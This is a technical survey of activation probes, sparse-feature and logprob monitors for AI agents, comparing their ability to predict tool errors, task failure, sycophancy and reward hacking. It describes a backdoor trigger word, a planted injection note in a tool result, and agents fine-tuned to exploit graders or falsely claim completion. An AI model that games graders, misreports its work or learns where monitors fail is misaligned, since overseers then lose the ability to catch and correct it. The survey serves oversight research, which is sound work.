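A probe's designer must first choose a layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a layer from the middle of Google's model, while *AERIC* uses the eighth layer from the end. The best layer depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tested all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. An upcoming failure to call a needed tool became fully readable only at layer 21, whereas wrong arguments were about equally readable at every layer. The safe procedure is to train a probe at each of several layers, compare them on validation data, and evaluate the best one on separate test data.

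The token position has to fit the target as well. For decisions about whether to call a tool, Ke and colleagues read the last token of the prompt. If the model reasons first, they read the token just before the marker that ends the reasoning, because the decision may form during it. For wrong arguments, they average over the whole call, because the argument values don't exist until the model writes them.

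The hidden state at the end of a prompt is the same for every attempt, but random sampling can make one attempt fail and another succeed, so the same state can receive conflicting labels. Ke and colleagues ran each prompt eight times and kept only the prompts where all eight attempts failed or all eight succeeded. This gives each prompt a consistent label but removes the borderline cases that a live monitor would have to score.

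If the probe reads more than one token, it has to pool them into a single score. Let hⱼ be the hidden state at token j, w the probe's weights, and sⱼ = w·hⱼ the score of that token. Mean pooling averages the sⱼ, and maximum pooling takes the highest. A third option is a moving average, mⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁, whose highest value becomes the final score. Attention pooling learns a second set of weights, q, that determines how much each token counts:

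s = Σ aⱼ sⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

Suppose one token in the stranger's email scores 5 and all the others score −1. Let q·h be 3 for the suspicious token and 0 for the others, and let α be 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues use.

| Pooling | Transcript of 4 tokens | Transcript of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 4.2 | −0.88 |
| Highest moving average | 2.1 | 2.0 |
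| Maximum | 5 | 5 |

Attention handles the short transcript well, but in the long one the 999 small weights add up to more than the single large one. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, though a longer transcript also has more harmless tokens that might score high by accident. An agent's transcript can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the choice of pooling matters more for agents than for short chats. Kramár and colleagues switched to maximum-based designs for their long inputs.

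Fitting the probe is ordinary logistic regression. The probe outputs p = σ(s + b), each training example has a label y of 1 or 0, and the training procedure looks for the weights with the lowest total loss, where the loss on one example is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

This loss is small when the probe gives a high probability to what happened. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, and a deployer may have only a few hundred labelled runs. With more weights than examples, a probe can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Designers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on data it was not trained on. All the steps of one run should go in either the training set or the test set, as in the evaluation by Wilhelm and Kao, because consecutive steps share most of their transcript and a probe could otherwise recognise the run.

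What a probe detects depends on its training labels, so probes on the same hidden states can detect quite different things. *AERIC* trains one small linear probe to predict whether harmful text will begin within a set number of tokens, and a second to recognise safe and supportive replies. A third uses the change in the hidden state since the prompt, and learns which changes lead to unsafe replies by comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The combined score is f − αc + βr, where f is the hazard, c the evidence of a safe reply and r the unsafe movement of the hidden state. The score subtracts c because a reply about a distressing subject can look hazardous and still be appropriate.

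Once trained, the probe takes little compute to run. Scoring one vector takes 3,584 multiplications, while a 7-billion-parameter model performs about 14 billion operations for every token. Copying the vector out of the model also adds little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* measured no detectable delay when its server handled one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight at once, not counting the probe itself. *AERIC* slowed generation by 2.34% with its three probes running.

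### Encoding, selecting and labelling sparse features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes

z = φ(Wh + b).

W has one row per feature, b holds one constant per feature, and in the simplest version φ replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, a second matrix, the decoder, maps z to an approximation of h. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so the network learns to represent each hidden state with only a few features.

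Computing features this way can lose information. In a small example with two numbers in the hidden state and three features, the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and every constant is −0.5. The hidden states (2, 0.3) and (2, −0.2) both become the features (1.5, 0, 0), so a probe on the hidden states could tell them apart, but no probe on the features could. A real autoencoder has tens of thousands of features and loses proportionally less, but it also drops whatever falls below its thresholds.

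Tatsat and Shater average over 32 tokens before encoding, which gives a different result from encoding each token and averaging the features. Suppose a feature's row gives 4 at one token and 0 at the other 31, with a constant of −0.5. Encoded on its own, the one token activates the feature at 3.5. After averaging, the row gives 0.125, which is below the 0.5 needed to activate the feature. Averaging first can therefore hide a single suspicious word, so it suits signals that last for many tokens.

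The next task is to cut down the number of features. For GPT-OSS 20B, Tatsat and Shater read six layers, and the feature numbers in one of them run past 106,000. They keep the features that best separate the classes, ending with 200 for the tool-need probe on this model, 2,000 for the same probe on Gemma 3 27B, and 1,000 for each risk probe. They then fit a logistic regression on z with a penalty added to the loss:

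λ₁ Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂ Σwᵢ²

Using only the first term gives the lasso, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Using only the second gives ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights without removing any. The elastic net uses both terms. When several features carry nearly the same signal, the lasso tends to keep one and discard the rest. It might keep a different one if the training set changed slightly, so an auditor should not assume that a feature missing from the list is irrelevant.

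Where possible, Tatsat and Shater check their machine-written feature labels against descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, but they don't treat those descriptions as ground truth. A label based on a feature's strongest activations may be a poor description of its weaker ones, which are far more common in use. In GPT-OSS, a feature for "coordinates, measurements" and one for legal and formal language are among the top five for both tool need and tool risk. Their ranking is as hard to explain as that of the "motivation" feature.

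Feature ablation tests how much the probe depends on particular features. Tatsat and Shater set the top-ranked features to zero, run the probe again and compare the outputs. On ten test steps, removing ten features from the GPT-OSS tool-need probe reversed four decisions and moved the probability by 0.431 on average. The Gemma probe depended much less on a few features, and removing 200 reversed only one decision in ten.

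These results describe only the probe. It sums the products wᵢzᵢ, so removing feature i changes the sum by exactly wᵢzᵢ, which anyone with the weights could calculate without an experiment. To find out whether the agent uses a feature, researchers would have to change the hidden state while the model is writing and see whether the agent acts differently. Tatsat and Shater leave that experiment to future work.

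### Using the model's own neurons

A monitor can also be sparse without an autoencoder. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number a and adds a × v to the hidden state, where v is a fixed vector for that neuron. Ke and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution as the length of what it adds, |a| × ‖v‖, so a neuron with a = −0.5 and a vector of length 3 contributes 1.5. They take the 3% of neurons with the largest average contribution in failed runs and the 3% with the largest average in successful runs, merge the two sets, and fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.

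A hidden-state probe needs access to the model's internals but no autoencoder, so it can be used on any open-weight model from the day of its release. For some targets, the final probe can be very small. Ke and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient set of neurons and found that one or two were enough to predict a missing tool call. These neurons have no description in words. A deployer could label them the same way as sparse features, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is the problem that led researchers to develop sparse autoencoders.

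A short list of neurons explains less than it appears to. Ke and colleagues found that random sets of neurons, of the same size and spread over the same layers, detected failures almost as well, with AUROCs within about 0.011. The signal is so redundant that the probe can read it from many different sets of neurons. Altering the neurons with the largest probe weights changed the model's behaviour no more than altering control neurons did, so the neurons that best reveal a decision can differ from those that produce it. However, a direction built from the combined output of the high-contribution neurons did change how often the model called tools.

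### The information ceiling

With fixed weights, a hidden state is a function of the tokens the model has processed. The logprobs are a function of the last layer's hidden state, and sparse features are a function of the hidden state at their own layer. A function's output can't contain information that its input lacks, so in principle an ideal probe on the hidden states could detect everything that an ideal probe on their sparse features could.

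This ranking assumes that both probes start from the same hidden states. The logprobs at a token depend on that token's state at layer 20 and, through the later layers, on the states of earlier tokens, so a probe that reads a single vector from layer 20 may miss information the logprobs contain. The ranking also assumes ideal probes. Tatsat and Shater got better predictions from raw hidden states than from sparse features on familiar data, but mixed results when they moved to another benchmark. A small set of features gives a probe fewer accidental patterns to learn, which can make up for the lost information.

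The same reasoning applies between hidden states and text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* states it as a proposition called the information ceiling. Let Y be the event to predict, such as an unauthorised payment. Let O be everything the text monitor can observe at a given moment, and let A = f(O) be a hidden state that the frozen model computes from it. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left side is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about Y when O is already known. It is zero because O determines A. Any alarm rule based on A can also be applied to O by first computing f(O). The best possible text monitor therefore makes no more errors than the best possible probe.

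The proposition holds only if O includes everything that went into A, and it places no limit on how hard the text monitor's rule is to find or run. If neither limitation mattered in practice, a deployer should spend everything on a better text monitor.

The text monitor often lacks part of the input. A provider may hide the agent's reasoning or its system prompt. Two runs could then have the same visible transcript, even if the hidden reasoning in one included the fact that the payee was not a supplier before the agent made the payment anyway. The hidden states could still distinguish the runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* requires anyone making a claim for a probe to declare such omissions. These omissions matter mostly to the provider and to outside evaluators with special access. A company that hosts the model itself has the reasoning as text, and giving it to the text monitor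 is simpler than building a probe.

The proposition allows the text monitor's rule to contain a complete copy of the agent, but a real text monitor is usually a different model without the agent's weights. For example, someone might tamper with the agent's training so that it obeys any email containing the word "kindly". The transcript includes the word, but nothing in the text marks it as suspicious. The agent's hidden state may change sharply after that word, and a probe could detect the change if its training examples included similar cases. For an observer who doesn't know f, the hidden state carries information about f as well as about the text. A reader model has different weights, so it lacks this information about f.

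Even an observer with the full input and the weights has limited data and computing time. The digits of a large number determine its prime factors, but finding those factors can take years. A probe starts with the results of the billions of operations the agent has already performed on each token of the email, so it may need only a few hundred examples to find the useful part. A text classifier might need far more examples to learn the same distinction from the words.

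This is probably the most common reason a probe helps in practice, but it is difficult to demonstrate. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a probe that predicts well on new data shows only that the information is accessible in the hidden states. If adding the probe improves on a text monitor, the probe has value relative to that monitor, but a stronger text monitor might erase the gain. To claim that a probe needs less data or computing than a text monitor, researchers have to give both the same amount, or show how each improves as the amount grows.

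The text and hidden states can't be used to predict with certainty which token the model will randomly sample next. In the tool-choice example, the last hidden state before the tool's name determines the probabilities, which are 0.55 for "pay" and 0.40 for "draft". Even the best monitor can give only those probabilities until the model samples the next token, which shows whether the assistant will send the money.

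## Controlled comparisons on fixed texts

Researchers often compare monitors on the same texts and labels, so that differences in their scores can't come from differences in the texts or labels. The texts are mostly single passages, short conversations and pieces of reasoning. An agent's transcript is far longer and includes the results of the agent's earlier actions, so the monitor that does best on fixed texts may not be the best for an agent.

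### Asking a model or training a probe

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared four monitors built on an earlier version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The simplest prompted the model with the text and a question, such as whether the text contained violence, and compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. A raw probe used the hidden state at the text's last token. A sparse probe used features from an autoencoder that had about 512,000, taking each feature's highest value in the text. A prompted probe added the question after the text and used the hidden state at the end of the prompt instead of the model's answer.

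The tests covered harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, the sentiment of film reviews, and the correctness of the model's own answers to obscure factual questions. The researchers sampled five answers to each factual question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. The test sets ranged from 522 passages to 2,030 answers.

Asking the model was a strong baseline that required no labelled examples. With few examples, the prompted probe was generally the best of the probes. With enough examples, all three kinds of probe could beat asking, and they did so by a wide margin on the factual answers, the only task in which the model had written all the text under test. The model's hidden states may reflect uncertainty about an answer even when it outputs "Yes" after being asked whether the answer is correct. Putting labelled examples into the prompt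 did not improve the model's results and tended to worsen them on harassment and violence.

The comparison somewhat favors probes. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. They also left out fine-tuned classifiers, which are often the default when labels are available. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best monitors on harassment and violence, although this was not a controlled test. None of the four tasks involves a tool call, so the results cannot show whether any of these monitors would detect a bad action.

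A prompted probe also takes more compute than a raw one, because the model has to process the text again with the question added. The amount depends on where the question goes. Suppose an operator asks ten questions of 30 tokens each about a 10,000-token transcript. If each question comes first, the model must process the whole transcript ten times, about 100,300 tokens in all. If the questions come last, the model can process the transcript once and reuse the result, for a total of 10,300 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end was almost as accurate as putting it at both ends.

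A probe that reuses hidden states from the original run avoids even that computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that such a probe can match a medium-sized language model with about a millionth of the computation. The task was to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B using synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on 6,461 texts from six other datasets. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some fine-tuned on the same synthetic conversations and others only prompted.

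The best probes had about the same AUROC as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. The difference was clearer at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

Counting operations per token is an easy way to check the claimed saving. A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, and an attention probe computes its dot product with two weight vectors, which takes about 33,000 operations. A text monitor with 12 billion parameters takes about 24 billion, roughly 700,000 times as many.

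But the calculation assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model is already running for other reasons. A company that rents a closed agent would have to run Llama as a reader model to get hidden states for the probe. The first 31 of Llama's 80 layers would take about 54 billion operations per token, more than twice as many as the 12-billion-parameter text monitor.

McKenzie and colleagues also measured how much labelled examples from deployment improve the probes. Adding just 32 of them to the synthetic training data helped, and with more, the probes beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. An operator can therefore start with synthetic data and improve the probe as reviewers label real cases.

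These results are hard to apply to agents mainly because the "high-stakes" label, like Tatsat and Shater's risk labels, does not distinguish a payment the employee requested from one the stranger planted. GPT-4o also labeled the test texts, and the researchers removed the cases it found ambiguous, so the test has few of the borderline cases a live monitor would face.

### Predicting what a model will do

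Violence and medical advice are easy to spot from the words of a text, but it is harder to tell what a model will do next or why it gave an answer. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks of the harder kind, using reasoning by Qwen3-32B and conversations with Gemma 3 27B. On most of them, they compared linear, attention and sparse-feature probes with a classifier that uses only word frequencies, and with GPT-5.2, which read the texts with a description of the task and sometimes a few labelled examples. The main score was the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly cleared, so random guessing gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

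In one task, the researchers cut off Qwen's reasoning just before it stated an answer. The question was whether it would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Qwen often rechecks an answer many times, so it may continue long after reaching one. To get reliable labels, the researchers continued each passage 50 times and kept only those where at least 45 continuations agreed on whether Qwen stopped in time. They also balanced the passage lengths, since longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end.

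Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on maths puzzles, even when its training examples came from other subjects. GPT-5.2, which rated the same passages from 0 to 100, reached only 0.60 to 0.62 in the easier setting, where any examples and tuning also came from maths puzzles. With a threshold tuned on chemistry questions, it predicted an ending in 93% of cases, although the true share was half. The test set had only 58 passages, but the gap between the probes and GPT-5.2 is large.

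This result does not show that the signal was missing from the text, because the word-frequency classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2. That classifier and the probes were trained on 46,160 examples, whereas GPT-5.2 had a handful at most, which may explain much of its failure.

In another task, users repeatedly told Gemma that its answers were wrong, and the monitors had to predict whether Gemma would use a command it had been told would delete it. Linear and sparse probes scored best at their chosen thresholds. But GPT-5.2's ratings had about the same AUROC as the probes, so its lower score came from a badly placed threshold.

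The ranking of monitors could also reverse when the questions changed. Ivanova and colleagues told Qwen that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer, then asked the monitors whether Qwen had followed the professor or reached the answer independently. On familiar kinds of questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and the attention probe scored 0.60. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the attention probe scored 0.67 and GPT-5.2 without examples scored 0.46. The second test used 20 questions, so its scores are imprecise.

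Probes or word frequencies beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks, but the researchers had looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 did badly with unfamiliar data. This count therefore overstates how often a trained probe would beat a language model in general. The researchers also say that most of the tasks do not resemble real deployments, largely because language-model monitors already do well on realistic tasks.

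Logprobs worked well on one of these tasks, detecting whether Qwen had changed its judgement of a moral dilemma to please the user. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and measured the entropy over the possible answers. On unfamiliar data about sarcasm, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.83, while the probes and GPT-5.2 fell to about chance on the main score. A likely reason is that a user's opinion has more influence when the model is undecided. The method requires many extra calls to the model, so it takes much more compute than reading the logprobs of an ordinary reply.

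### What a second reading loses

A prompted probe relies on a second reading of the text and doesn't use the hidden states from the original run. The same is true when an operator runs an agent's transcript through a reader model. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor loses without those original hidden states.

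In their main task, a model reads a forum story and judges whether its author was in the wrong, answering A or B without any reasoning. It answers once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint, in which the user says which answer they favour. The researchers keep only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. The label is "yes" if the model had given the other answer to the neutral prompt, and "no" otherwise. The monitor sees only the conversation with the hint, so it has to infer whether the hint changed the answer.

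They built a second task around a simple agent. The model acts as a strict maintainer of a software project, calls a tool to fetch a proposed code change, and accepts or rejects it. The tool's result includes a planted note claiming that a human has already approved the change and telling the model to accept it. For each accepted change, the monitor must predict whether the model would have rejected it without the note.

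The monitor is the model itself plus a small set of trained weights that switch on only after the conversation ends. It then receives a question, such as whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and learns to answer "Yes" or "No". It can use everything the model stored at every layer and token while processing the conversation. To check that the monitor could read information absent from the text, the researchers added a random vector to a hidden state, with either a positive or a negative sign. The monitor learned to tell the signs apart.

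The experiment then varies what the model processes before the monitor switches on:

| Condition | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Original | The exact tokens of the original conversation |
| System-prompted | The same conversation, after an added notice that it is a replay |
| Serialized | The same words, packed into a single user message with tags |
| Paraphrased | A reworded version in the original chat format |

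The researchers trained a separate monitor for each condition and tested it on conversations in the same form. The labels always came from the original conversation. If the original hidden states held important information missing from the text, monitors in the other three conditions should have done much worse.

They also tested two simpler scores. One came from asking the unmodified model the same question. The other was the logprob margin, here the logprob of the alternative answer minus that of the hinted answer. A higher margin means a closer decision, which a hint could more easily have changed.

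The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs with different divisions of the data.

| Monitor | Stories: Qwen3-14B | Stories: Qwen3-32B | Stories: Gemma 4 12B | Stories: Gemma 4 31B | Code: Qwen3-14B | Code: Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Logprob margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
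| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Monitors that used the original computations beat the other trained monitors in every column, but usually by a small margin. On the stories, they led the best alternative by 0.004 to 0.014, and for Gemma 4 12B the confidence interval for that lead included zero. Most of what the monitors learned was therefore still available when the same model read the same words in a different context.

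Paraphrasing caused a larger loss, 0.07 to 0.10 on the stories. In 13% to 17% of the test cases, the rewording changed the label because the model gave a different answer to the neutral prompt. All the monitors did worse on these cases, and the advantage of using the original computations was often larger. The logprob margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. An operator normally has the exact transcript and no reason to paraphrase it, but summarising a long run before passing it to a monitor could cause a similar loss.

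On the code task, the logprob tier's performance depended heavily on the target. The margin was nearly as good as a trained monitor on the stories, but close to chance for Qwen3-14B on the code. This would fit the suspicion that a model can follow a planted instruction with high confidence. For Gemma 4 12B, the margin had the highest AUROC, but its lead over the original-computation monitor was within statistical error.

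The loss from serialization was also larger on the code task, at 0.036 for Qwen and 0.053 for Gemma. The serialized version omitted the tool description as well as changing the format, so part of the loss may come from the missing text. The agent makes only one tool call and a one-token decision, and the planted note is always the same. The two larger models were unusable because they accepted or rejected nearly everything.

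Oldfield and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B by giving the monitor the conversation without the hint and having it predict whether a hint would change the answer. The original computations helped too, so their advantage doesn't depend on detecting that the model is following a hint. The hidden states may also reflect how strongly the model favours its answer.

The experiment also suggests that a company hosting its own model could store only the transcript and replay it later to get the hidden states. Even the "original" monitors used replayed hidden states, and in a check on Qwen3-14B, monitors trained on live hidden states performed almost identically.

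This experiment does not address the harder problem faced by a company that rents a closed agent. Every condition used the model that had given the answer, whereas a separate reader model has different weights and might have judged the story differently without the hint. The loss from using another model could be much larger than 0.014. Oldfield and colleagues describe the related evidence as mixed, reporting that Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models explain their own activations better than other models can, while two studies from 2026 found no consistent benefit from activations over text alone. Oldfield and colleagues' own experiment has no text monitor built on a different model, so it can't show whether a strong outside reader would have done as well.

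### Dense or sparse probes

A few of these monitors used sparse features, and the rest used ordinary hidden states or the text. A probe on ordinary hidden states is called dense because it can use every number in the hidden-state vector. Researchers disagree about whether converting those numbers into sparse features makes a probe more accurate.

Much of the published evidence favours dense probes. Tillman and Mossing summarise two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, that compared sparse probes with conventional methods on a wide range of datasets. According to their summary, sparse probes rarely beat the best alternative and brought little or no benefit unless the probe took each feature's highest value across the text. Both studies also found that sparse probes performed worse on unfamiliar data. Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a small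 gain from sparse features on familiar data, but the same weakness on unfamiliar data.

Tillman and Mossing's results are the best evidence for sparse probes. With many labelled examples, their sparse probe beat the raw probe on harassment, violence and factual answers, and roughly matched the prompted probe without processing the text a second time. They recommend the sparse probe when the operator has the resources to train an autoencoder but not to run extra computation on each text.

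However, Tillman and Mossing's sparse probe collected evidence from the whole text, while their raw probe read only the last token. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently poorly on high-stakes conversations, and that dense probes that use every token did best. Some of the apparent benefit of sparse features may therefore come from reading more tokens. The results on film reviews support this explanation. The last token of these reviews held most of the useful information, and the sparse probe that searched the whole text did worse than the raw probe when there were few examples. A sparse probe that read only the last token was competitive with the raw probe. A fair test would compare the sparse probe with a dense attention probe, which Tillman and Mossing did not include.

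Ivanova and colleagues compared sparse and dense probes, and neither kind was consistently better. An attention probe explained 42% of the variation in how undecided Qwen was partway through its reasoning, while the sparse and linear probes both did worse than always predicting the average. On other datasets, the attention probe also fell below that baseline. When the task was to recognise an unusual answer, the sparse probe kept 89% of its score on unfamiliar questions and the linear probe's score fell the most, but all the scores were close to chance. In Tatsat and Shater's agent data, which the next section covers, dense probes also did better on familiar cases.

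Both kinds of probe need labelled examples, but a sparse probe also depends on the autoencoder's training data. Tillman and Mossing trained their autoencoder on 136 billion tokens of general text and another 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. Even so, when they trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, the sparse probe did worse than a raw probe with similar accuracy in English. The dense prompted probe needed fewer labels and generalized better. An operator with few labels and no autoencoder has little reason to start with sparse features.

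The stronger argument for sparse features is that people can inspect them. With enough training examples, a harassment detector using ten of 512,000 features was competitive. A reviewer could read texts that activate each of the ten and judge whether the feature relates to harassment, but would have no comparable way to check the thousands of weights in a dense probe.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, went further by using single features as monitors. The study has five stages: deciding what to look for, extracting features, testing whether they influence the model, changing the inputs, and estimating the cost of deployment. It uses GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on 2,000 such sentences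 and selected ten features that responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer.

Each feature had an AUROC of 1.00, even when Munigety changed the places and objects or rewrote the sentence frame. At a fixed threshold, however, false alarms rose from 1% to 3% with the new words and 4% with the new frame. None of the ten selected features was the strongest for any of eight new names. Three other features were strongest instead, including one that responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate alike. A monitor with one feature per name would have needed a new search for features.

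A text search for "Mary" would have achieved the same perfect score, because none of the negative examples contained the name. The choice of examples also weakens Munigety's estimate that the monitor could reduce the cost of a customer-service model's mistakes by 99.1%. The positive examples were sentences in which a given name was the right answer, not sentences that the model had got wrong, so the study never measured how many mistakes the monitor would catch.

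Its most useful finding for auditors comes from removing features while the model runs. Removing one feature lowered the model's raw-score preference for the right name by an average of 0.89 in the original sentences but only 0.42 in the new frame, even though the features responded almost as strongly there. With fifteen removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of sentences. Among the ten selected features, those that responded most exclusively to one name tended to have the least effect on the output. An auditor who ranks features by how cleanly they match a concept could therefore focus on features that have little effect on the output.

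## Recorded agent runs: predicting task failure and tool errors

A recorded agent run shows what the agent did at each step and how the task ended. Researchers can have a monitor score only the early steps, then compare the score with what happened afterwards. Most such studies try to predict either whether the whole run will fail or whether the agent is about to make a mistake with a tool.

### Stopping a run early

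If the expense assistant misreads its instructions at the first step, it may work for another twenty steps before it gives up, and the company pays for every token. A monitor that detected the failure early could stop the run. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this and tests it with three different scores while keeping everything else the same.

The recorded runs come from three small open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent follows recipes to make an item from ingredients. In WebShop, it searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a request. Each model made eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four attempts at each of 200 WebShop tasks, for 800 runs in each environment.

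After each of the first six steps, the system computes a score and stops the run if the score is above a threshold. The hidden-state score comes from a linear probe on the last token of the agent's latest action. The surface score uses five numbers: the mean logprob of the tokens in the latest action, the same mean over earlier steps, the number of tokens the agent generated, the length of the transcript so far, and the number of earlier steps whose results contained words such as "error" or "invalid". The combined score uses the hidden state and all five numbers.

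Stopping a run that would have succeeded is the worst mistake, so the researchers tuned each version to let 95% of the successful runs finish. They measured the share of generated tokens each version saved. In WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden-state score saved 41.6% and the surface score 9.9%. In TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%. The surface score was also weaker in the other four settings, and the combined score never improved on the hidden state alone.

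Hidden states helped most at the start of a run. Surface scores were barely better than guessing at the first step and became informative around the third or fourth, when more than a third of the runs had already ended. With Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after one step. With Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, its AUROC was 0.59 after the first step and 0.90 after the third.

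Checking at several steps saved more tokens than checking once, because the signal appears at different times. But a successful run must then pass every check, so the number stopped by mistake can add up. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass only 96%. The researchers therefore searched for the thresholds that saved the most tokens on validation runs while letting enough successful runs finish, and they offer a way to certify the result on fresh runs. With the combined score and a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish, checking at several steps saved 24.7% of the tokens in WebShop with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 2.8% for the best single check.

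The surface score is a fairly weak baseline. It averages logprobs over the whole action, which can mask a single token with very low probability, and it uses almost none of the transcript's content. A language model reading the transcript might detect at the third step that the agent was about to buy the wrong product. The experiment shows that hidden states can outperform simple statistics, but it doesn't compare them with a good text monitor. It also doesn't isolate the contribution of logprobs, because only two of the five numbers come from them.

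The savings are also estimates from replayed runs, and they count generated tokens, not time or money. An operator must first collect labelled runs, then pay for monitoring. Suppose the labelled runs cost as much as 800 ordinary runs and monitoring adds 2% to the cost of each later run. A system that saves 41.6% breaks even after 800 / (0.416 − 0.02), or about 2,000 runs. A system that saves 9.9% and adds no monitoring cost breaks even after about 8,000. Neither figure accounts for the value of successful runs that the system stops by mistake.

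Token savings can be small even when the probe ranks runs fairly well. Ruan and colleagues also tested the system on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, where Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs. The probe had an AUROC of 0.764, but the system saved only 2.4% of the tokens at the 95% target. It stopped very few runs because there were so few successful ones for setting the thresholds.

### Uncertain agents and cheating agents

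Token probabilities did better in Wilhelm and Kao's work, which also used ALFWorld. They added actions that let the agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming it had finished the task. They then fine-tuned the agent's model on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), or mixtures of the two. At each step, the monitor predicted the agent's next action.

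The main results cover 7,322 steps by versions of Qwen. The next action was bad in 53% of them, which includes invalid moves and moves that undid earlier progress. It was an explicit exploit, such as choosing the easy grader, in 2.5%. The table shows the gain in average precision, a measure of how many alarms are correct across all possible thresholds. The gain is measured relative to random scores, whose average precision would equal the share of target cases.

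| Signals | Gain for bad actions | Gain for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Score from sparse features | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Entropy | 0.102 | not listed |
| Sparse-feature score and entropy | not listed | 0.131 |
| All internal signals and context | 0.164 | 0.111 |

Entropy was clearly better than the sparse-feature score at predicting bad actions, while the sparse-feature score was informative about exploits. This difference probably comes from how the researchers built the score. They trained an autoencoder with 8,000 features, then a classifier that distinguishes a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on harmless examples. The score therefore measures how much the agent resembles a reward-hacking model. An agent that isn't cheating but is uncertain where to find a plate will take many bad actions without resembling such a model, so entropy, which measures uncertainty, predicts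 those actions better.

A model that cheats confidently may have low entropy. The version of Qwen that exploited the game most often had a mean entropy of 0.465, compared with 0.589 for the version trained only on harmless examples. These averages don't show that entropy fell before each exploit.

The result for bad actions is weak evidence about how much information each tier holds. Wilhelm and Kao fitted a regression to predict bad actions, but its only sparse-feature inputs were summaries of a score designed for something else. A probe trained directly on the hidden states to predict bad actions might have beaten entropy. They also computed entropy over the whole vocabulary, whereas most services return log-probabilities for only a short list of tokens, and they did not test how well entropy estimated from such a list would work.

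Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps by the sparse-feature score alone would raise 1,464 alarms and catch 68% of the exploits, or about 125 of 184, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be correct. Adding all the other signals and the context lowered the share caught to 60%, even though average precision rose slightly. For bad actions, flagging 20% of steps by the sparse-feature score caught 19.7%, about what random flagging would catch.

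Part of the success on exploits may come from recognising which version of the model is acting. One version, trained on a mixture, chose the easy grader in 22.5% of its 609 steps, or about 137 actions, which is three quarters of all the exploits in the data. Its average sparse-feature score was much higher than the harmless version's (0.89 against 0.50). An operator normally runs one version, so this difference would not help. There is some evidence of a signal within a version, because the score had an AUROC of 0.834 on this version's steps at one limit on reasoning length. However, that is the best of several results and includes only 39 exploits.

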